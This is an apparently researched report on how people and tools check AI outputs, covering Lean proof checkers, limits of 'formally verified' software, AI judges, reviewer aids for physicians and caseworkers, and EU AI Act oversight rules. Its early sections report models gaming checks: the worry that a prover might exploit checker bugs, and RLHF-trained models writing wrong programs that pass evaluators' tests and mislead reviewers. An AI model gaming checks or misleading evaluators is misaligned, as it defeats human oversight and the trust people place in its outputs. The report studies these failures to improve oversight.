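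The checkers are software, and they have had bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless asked, but the worry is reasonable because a system that keeps trying until something passes is also searching for weaknesses in the check. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including one that Breitner wrote, therefore come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, given the usual axioms of set theory.

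Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, but the risk of circularity is limited because the checkers produced the verdict, he published the scripts so anyone could repeat the work, and other people got the same result on their own machines.

An independent check can be harder to arrange when it needs a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the blogger a machine with 96 cores. For the Riemann hypothesis, a group including Anthropic staff soon posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein ran six checkers on it in five hours.

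### What people still have to read

The checkers guarantee that the theorem written in Lean follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that it is the theorem they care about. For the Riemann hypothesis this is short:

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In words, every zero of the function $\zeta$ lies on one vertical line in the complex plane, apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers. A reader also needs to check how Lean defines $\zeta$. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it more than a year before the proof appeared. So neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.

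Such statements are easy to get wrong. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n \geq 3$. It looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, although nobody could prove it.

A slip that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose the code required $n$ to be both at least 3 and below 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would hold automatically, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

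The statements of some theorems take a lot of work to read. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof gives some reassurance, since many mistakes would make the statement false and so impossible to prove, but it would not reveal mistakes that make the statement easier to prove.

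A reader can also be wrong about which theorem a computer has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more. A reader who assumed that a computer had checked the main result would have been wrong, even though the check itself was correct.

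Mathematicians also became certain of the Riemann hypothesis before they had a readable explanation. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims in classical terms and proves none of them outright. Mathematicians can already use the result, but they still need the explanation if they hope to adapt the proof's ideas to another problem.

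### What "verified" covers in software

Proofs about software use the same kind of checking, but it is harder to say what the proof should establish. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

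Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points for fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see if it crashes. Claude proved that the programs would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 MB. This is a far stronger guarantee than a test can give, because a test can only try some of the inputs.

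The statement that Claude "verified 123 libraries" does not mean that the libraries have no bugs, though someone could easily take it that way. A program that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy the proof, as long as it exited normally. The proof would not cover a 100 MB file, or parts of the library that the test never reaches. It also applies only to a model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux, so a user with a different processor would need another argument.

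Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the verified properties and the system they were verified for. He credits Anthropic and Theorem with stating their limits. He also points out that because they proved facts about the compiled program, people need to trust the model of the machine and of Linux instead of the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

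Faults turn up in the parts of a system that are assumed to be correct in a proof. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz-testing a verified version of zlib, a common compression library, and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. Cody Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation site, examined a project to verify a system called SP1 Hypercube. The project had established strong security properties for parts of the system, but it had known limitations, and reviewers later found more gaps.

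The proofs are still useful despite these cases. A proof that rules out crashes on all inputs under 64 MB removes a large class of attacks, and no amount of reading Claude's reasoning could give the same assurance.

### When the check is a person's approval

Most outputs that people review have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. For a summary or a diagnosis, the check is often a person's judgment, and developers also train models on such judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the language model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

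Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects the people who check a model's outputs. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers saw the model's argument and had three minutes to choose between two answers. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

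The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using ratings from that particular task or general ratings of chatbot answers.

| | Reading, task ratings | Reading, general ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All evaluation errors, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All evaluation errors, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
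| Rise in overall approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the worst case, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

The figures also show whether the evaluators had become readier to approve or worse at telling right from wrong. Let $\Delta A$ be the rise in approvals and $\Delta E$ the rise in errors, both per 100 outputs. If the share of right outputs stays the same, then

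$$\text{extra wrong outputs accepted} = \frac{\Delta A + \Delta E}{2}, \qquad \text{extra right outputs accepted} = \frac{\Delta A - \Delta E}{2}$$

For programs, evaluators accepted about 14 more wrong outputs and almost the same number of right ones. For the reading model trained on task ratings, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. So the training mainly made evaluators worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

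Evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings to train on, so they imitated this habit by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. The trained model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators came up with, even though it had never seen them. Its programs were also harder to read, which left people more dependent on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

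When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actually being correct, its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than training itself, made the outputs misleading.

Three minutes is too short to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. The limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the increase by itself, but people with more time might have caught more errors. The models were very small by today's standards, and the result for programs was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The experiment is best read as an early demonstration that ordinary training can make human checking less reliable, and its percentages are a poor guide to current models.

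### Asking another AI to check

An AI checker can review far more outputs than a person can, but its judgment may be affected by the account of steps that comes with an output, even when that account contains no new evidence. Chen and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 4,560 judgments by five models. The models rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer.

The 19 tasks asked for restaurants that met several conditions, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and reasonable prices. An assistant's recommendation either met every condition or broke exactly one, and the customer reviews shown to the checker always included one that exposed the problem. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied only the account of how the assistant had supposedly reached its answer. They wrote these accounts from templates:

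- no account at all;
- a four-step summary;
- a walk through each condition;
- the same walk with a claim to have double-checked one condition, which was false whenever the recommendation was wrong.

The checkers did not miss more errors, even when an account falsely claimed double-checking. But they rejected 60% of correct recommendations when given either of the two longest accounts, compared with 39% when given no account. The claims of additional checks seem to have given them more to doubt.

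About 60% of the mistaken rejections happened because the checkers could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews removed that complaint, but three of the models still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew more elaborate. With labels, the share of correct work that Google's Gemma rejected rose from 5% to 30%. Two Claude models showed no clear increase, though without labels they rejected between a fifth and two-fifths of correct work regardless of the account.

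The harm depends on how accurate the original system is. Suppose 95% of 1,000 recommendations are right. At the average rates without labels, a detailed account would raise the number of correct recommendations rejected from about 370 to 570, while the checker would catch less than one extra error. If people then have to review the rejected recommendations, they end up doing most of the work the checker was meant to save them. The checker's stated confidence may not help them sort the rejections. The stated confidence of Alibaba's Qwen averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

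Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the account before the checker sees it. That makes sense when the checker has all the evidence, as in these tasks. They did not test errors that the evidence fails to reveal, such as an agent's hidden shortcut. In those cases, a checker might have little besides the account to rely on, and a false account could do more damage.

Adding more AI checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% do. Chen and colleagues cite research in which language models favoured their own outputs, so a model is a particularly weak checker of its own work. The people who checked the Riemann proof used programs by different authors for much the same reason.

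### When a check is enough

A reviewer can accept a result without understanding the reasoning, but only if the check tests the property that matters for the decision, its outcome does not depend on the system under review, and the reviewer knows what the check covers. The pneumonia model would have passed an independent test on past patients, but that test would not have measured what doctors needed to know. Wen's evaluators asked the right question about each program, but training had already taught the model to get past the tests they were likely to use.

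Recalculating OxRec scores would have been enough for someone looking for a software fault, because it would have shown whether the software followed the published formula. But a matching score would not have shown that the formula predicted reoffending well, so an officer would have been wrong to take it as proof that a client was dangerous.

When the outcome is still uncertain, an overseer can check only part of the work, such as the arithmetic or the input data. A caseworker can confirm that a score used the right family history, but she has to judge for herself whether a child will be safe at home.

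## What helps reviewers judge AI outputs more accurately?

A caseworker often has to decide before anyone can know how a case will turn out, but her employer can have her answer before she sees the AI's answer, warn her about doubtful outputs, give her sources, explain the model's reasoning more clearly or tell her later how her cases ended. Any of these might reduce overreliance, but they are most useful if they help her tell right outputs from wrong ones and don't just change how readily she accepts them.

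### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an influential early test of cognitive forcing with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

In one study, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the highest-carbohydrate ingredient. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some had to click a button to see it.

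When the AI targeted the wrong ingredient, people with one of these three forcing designs followed it less often than people who saw everything at once (48% vs. 64%) and picked the right ingredient more often (27% vs. 8%). Over all the questions, however, the two groups did about equally well (57% and 56%).

The forcing designs must therefore have led people to miss some right answers elsewhere. The averages imply that people accepted about 67% of the AI's right choices with forcing and 72% without it. On those rough figures, discrimination ($d'$) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and the acceptance threshold ($c$) from about −0.5 to −0.2. People got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but they also became stricter with an AI that was right three times out of four, which offset most of the gain.

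Thirty seconds is a long wait in a study whose 26 questions took 15 minutes on average. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI's suggestion was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to change the decision.

They also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, those people improved from 8% to 29% at picking the ingredient, and the rest improved from 9% to 26%, a similar gain. The groups differed more clearly on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement.

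### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

A trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 was less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI assisting them had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but it correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

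Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. As the AI got worse, the accuracy of the physicians' final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who had answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers, so the first group accepted 48% of the AI's bad advice and the second group accepted 35%. Based on the spread of scores, the 12.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. The result is therefore weak evidence that answering first does harm, but much better evidence that it brought no large benefit.

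Answering first also did not clearly raise scores over the whole trial, so there is no sign that it improved discrimination. It did require reviewers to judge every recording twice.

The physicians who answered first kept their skill, as their initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. From the second block onwards, those answers were more accurate than their final ones, so many physicians must have had the right answer and then given it up.

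Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said it had got worse. Physicians' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

### Why the results conflict

Answering first gives a reviewer an independent opinion, but it doesn't tell them whose answer to believe when the two disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers, a physician is right with probability $u$ and the AI with probability $a$, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then

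$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{a(1-u)}{a(1-u) + u(1-a)}$$

A physician who is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time should expect the AI to be right in 89% of their disagreements, so it makes sense to change the answer. If the AI is really right only half the time, it is right in only 25% of the disagreements, and the same physician should nearly always keep their own answer. The physicians in the trial had an outdated accuracy figure, and they had no step in the procedure where they could learn which of their answers were right.

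People judging the meals could also find the AI's mistakes by looking more closely. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a person who had noticed bread on the plate could see that it was missing from the list. The heart-sound system showed two graphs of each recording, but these didn't explain why it had answered "normal" or "abnormal", and physicians who answered first had already seen the same graphs. In the last block, the graphs came from a different recording. Physicians could tell from this that the system was faulty, but not which answer was right.

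The results conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. Buçinca and colleagues, often cited for finding a drop in overreliance, found no gain in overall accuracy either. They also pooled three designs, which did not differ clearly, while Schlicker and colleagues tested only one. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, seeing the AI's diagnosis first made physicians defer to it more but did not clearly change their final accuracy.

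Cognitive forcing can also make people rely too much on their own views. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone before they saw an AI's answer. They were right 37% of the time at first and 50% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much friction can overload people and lower their performance.

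Physicians' first answers may be more useful to the hospital than to the physicians themselves. If physicians are right 75% of the time, they can be expected to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 27% of recordings, and with an AI that is always wrong on 75%. One physician with ten recordings might attribute the extra disagreements to a bad day, but software that counted disagreements across a department would soon show the increase. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to notice such failures.

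### Warning lights

The physicians in the heart-sound study had a single accuracy figure for all the recordings. Warnings about particular cases could help reviewers more, because they can show which outputs are doubtful.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to diagnose six written cases with or without a "nudge". The study followed up the trial in Pakistan in which physicians reasoned less well with flawed advice. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which the researchers had altered to include serious errors in three cases.

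The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three models were completely confident.

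Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases, a substantial effect for a signal that can be read at a glance. Sessions lasted about 75 minutes in both groups, so the trial does not show how much time a red light would add in a clinic, where a physician could stop to investigate.

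The score combines cases with good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether physicians got better at telling the two apart. The two parts of the nudge should have different effects. A general accuracy figure can only change how readily physicians accept advice overall, while a light that turns red mostly for bad recommendations gives them information about which ones to doubt. Since the treated group had both, the trial can't show which part helped.

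Two features of the trial probably made the light look more useful than it would be in practice. First, the researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. Second, half of the recommendations were bad. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of bad recommendations and 20% of good ones. At the trial's error rate, 80% of red lights would be correct, but if only 5% of recommendations were bad, just 17% would be. Physicians who repeatedly find nothing wrong may then stop checking the recommendations that the light flags.

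### Sources and contradictions

Sources give reviewers something to check after a warning has shown them where to look. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared sources with explanations. Its 308 participants each answered eight two-choice questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot, Theta, answered half of them correctly. Its answers appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

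The table gives the share of Theta's answers that people accepted, with discrimination and threshold worked out from those averages.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 0.97 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 1.07 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 1.32 |
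| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 1.37 |

Discrimination between right and wrong answers starts below zero because the researchers chose questions where the wrong answer sounds more plausible. Explanations mostly made people readier to accept whatever Theta answered. Sources improved discrimination and barely changed people's threshold for accepting an answer. They added about 21 seconds per question and raised overall accuracy from 44.5% to 52.6%, which works out to a little over four minutes of extra time for each additional right answer.

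Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers again, from 68% to 77%. An organisation that wants reviewers to check sources may do better to leave the explanation out or hide it behind a button.

People opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right and accepted Theta's wrong answer on the other 63%. Those who didn't open one got 24% right. Opening a source also meant taking about twice as long. The people who opened sources chose to do so, so they may have been more careful anyway.

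The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't count on elsewhere. Some participants also saw the presence of links as a sign of credibility, so bad links might do harm even when nobody opens them.

Contradictions seemed to help people catch mistakes too. One of Theta's explanations had more than two-thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. But only three of the wrong answers had contradictory explanations, and those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so it is also unclear whether contradictions would have led people to reject right answers just as readily.

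Kim and colleagues propose highlighting contradictions for users. Users would then not have to find them on their own, but a tool that also flagged harmless slips in correct answers could make them stricter without making them more accurate.

### Different help for different tasks

In Kim's experiment, explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and Haag's review found that adding them to an AI's answer had almost no benefit on average. But Cohen and colleagues found a task where explanations helped a great deal. They split 80 people into groups of 20 and gave each person ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks what follows from a written argument. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly.

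| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A change in people's threshold for accepting the AI's answers cannot explain the last row. Someone who only lowers this threshold will accept more right answers but correct fewer wrong ones. People who read the model's explanations did better on both counts, so they must have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones or at solving the problems themselves. They were also the only group to do better than the AI's 60%. The effect of showing probabilities looks more like a change in threshold, since people who saw them accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones.

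The model's explanations gave no such benefit on visual puzzles, where the solver works out which pattern completes a grid. People who read the explanations corrected 16% of the AI's wrong answers, while people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. That difference could be due to chance, and the two groups saw answers from different models.

The contrast probably arises because a reader can compare each sentence of a logical explanation with the argument on the page, while a description of shapes in a grid is harder to match to the picture. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

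The LSAT result still needs to be replicated. Each person saw only four wrong answers, so the result depends heavily on how ChatGPT-5 happened to explain those. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of them may be a copying error.

They also calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if the AI had decided whenever it clearly favoured one option and people had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people who saw the probabilities decided everything. Reviewers would also save time because they would see fewer cases. But the 69.5% figure is based on answers people had already given, and the approach depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, because no one would review the mistakes it made confidently.

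### Drawing the reasoning

Reviewers also need to be able to read the reasoning they are given. A small DeepSeek reasoning model writes an average of more than 15,000 tokens per maths question, according to *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025). Their system uses another language model to divide this text into phases, label them and summarise each step. It then displays the result as nested blocks or a timeline, and users can click a step to read the original text.

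In a test with 18 people, both diagrams helped users describe the model's strategy more accurately than the raw text did. Users also reported less effort with the diagrams, but such impressions can differ from measured understanding. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study, for example, preferred the formats in which they found fewer errors.

Felder and colleagues measured whether people understood the reasoning text, not how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones or where they set their threshold for accepting an answer. They also don't claim that the text is faithful, and drawing it more clearly cannot make it so.

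Impressions were also a poor guide in the puzzle experiment where people answered in stages. When Cohen and colleagues showed participants an explanation after the AI's answer, confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. A company that relied on a user survey would have concluded that the explanation helped.

A diagram like ReTrace's could still help a reviewer find a particular step in a long text or an agent's run more quickly. The reviewer would then need to read the original text at that step, which ReTrace keeps available.

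### Finding out who was right

People might judge an AI better if they learned afterwards whether it had been right, but most experiments never tell them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed in 2024. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

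For each result, they compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Without feedback, the combination did worse by 0.17 standard deviations. With feedback it did better by 0.12, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI also gave explanations:

- without feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 (95% credible interval, −0.48 to −0.11);
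- with feedback, it did better by 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48).

This comparison reflects how well people tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones, because a person working with an AI can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone only by choosing correctly, case by case, whose judgment to follow. If feedback does make the combination better than both, people must be learning when the AI is likely to be wrong.

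The evidence that feedback helps is still thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, and the true effect could be zero or negative. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. The pattern did hold when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time. Marusich and colleagues told participants the right answer after each of 20 cases, but explanations still did not improve their accuracy. The physicians in the drug experiments saw whether each patient recovered, but they continued to believe in a worthless label.

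Feedback should work best for noticing that a system has broken down. An AI that is right 96% of the time has less than a 1% chance of making three or more mistakes in ten recordings. The AI in the heart-sound trial made four in the second block, so physicians who had learned the right answers would have had good reason to suspect a fault by the twentieth recording.

Learning where a good system tends to fail takes much longer. If it is wrong once in a hundred cases, a reviewer who handles 20 cases a day will see about one mistake a week, and the mistakes may have nothing in common. Pooling the mistakes that a department has found would give each reviewer more to learn from.

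Feedback can take years to arrive. A probation officer has to wait two years to learn whether an OxRec prediction came true. Some feedback never arrives. For example, a caseworker who places a child in care can't find out what would have happened at home. An agency could avoid part of the delay by including closed cases with known outcomes in training sessions, but its staff would have less time for open cases.

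## What must overseers be shown by law, and would it help them?

Reviewers, regulators and the people affected by a decision need different information. Telling the woman in Michigan about mismatched pay records would have helped her clear her name, but a regulator could not have learned from that that MiDAS was wrong in thousands of other cases. European law already gives affected people some rights to an explanation, but its main duties towards reviewers do not apply until December 2027.

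### What the AI Act requires for reviewers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A reviewer usually works for the deployer. The duties that matter most here apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or decisions on public benefits. Others are part of products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

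Under *Article 13* of the EU's amended AI Act, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that might change that accuracy. Good instructions could have warned the pneumonia doctor that the score predicted deaths under the care hospitals had given in the past.

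The instructions must also describe any technical means of explaining an output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore probably sell a system that gives no reasons for individual outputs, provided deployers could still interpret those outputs. The instructions go to the deployer as an organisation, and Article 13 does not ensure that the caseworker who reads the scores sees the instructions.

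*Article 14* deals with the reviewer directly. Providers must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that people tend to rely on it too much (the Act uses the term automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

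The aim of correct interpretation is broader than catching errors, since it would also cover a doctor misreading a correct score. The aim about automation bias is more modest: overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency, but the Act doesn't limit how often they may give in to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers neglects system design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and that the awareness rule will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a training course mentions automation bias, but would find it much harder to prove that a particular caseworker accepted a particular score because of it.

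Article 14 prescribes an actual check in one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work, where a false match could do serious harm.

Deployers have their own duties under *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses causes of error that would remain even with a perfectly transparent system, such as a reviewer who lacks the skill to judge a case or the authority to disagree. Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Those duties serve regulators and may be the best chance of finding a fault like OxRec's swapped formulas.

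### A later start

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, changed the timetable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Articles 13, 14 and 26 follow these dates.

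Many systems will have longer to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, shows that the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use on the start date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030. The Spanish police could therefore keep using VioGén unchanged for more than three years before these duties applied, assuming that such a simple algorithm counts as AI.

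### What the person affected can ask for

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken".

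An agency could meet that duty without knowing how the model works. It might tell a parent that a risk score had selected her claim and that an official had then rejected it because a receipt was missing. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper by the consumer group BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Knowing about the missing receipt would enable the parent to do that, but knowing the score's hidden weights might not.

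The change to the timetable postponed only parts of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. It may still be hard to use. The rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, and a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until they apply. The exemption for systems already in use might also cover the right to an explanation. Courts have not settled either point.

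Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. AlgoSoc therefore considers it secondary to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

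Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made these articles much stronger. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The agency would not tell her how it had weighted her data, arguing that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe her no explanation, and the bank, which did owe her one, would lack the information to give it.

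Having a person at the end of the process does not automatically place a decision outside Article 22. But it is hard to tell when a reviewer draws too strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a low score. A regulator might look for the same pattern elsewhere by counting how often staff depart from the system. But staff may rarely do so either because they are careless or because they are careful and the system is accurate, and an employer who wanted to prove human involvement could ask them to overrule more outputs.

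The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The Court held that she could ask for a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet believed the information contained trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

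The words "actually applied" amount to a legal demand for faithfulness. A language model's sensible reason for a refusal would not satisfy it if that reason had no connection to what produced the score. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. Such explanations did not measurably improve accuracy in Haag's review of experiments, but those experiments tested people who were sorting cases. An applicant who learns that one unpaid bill changed the result can challenge it if she knows she paid the bill.

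### How a reviewer can reduce someone's rights

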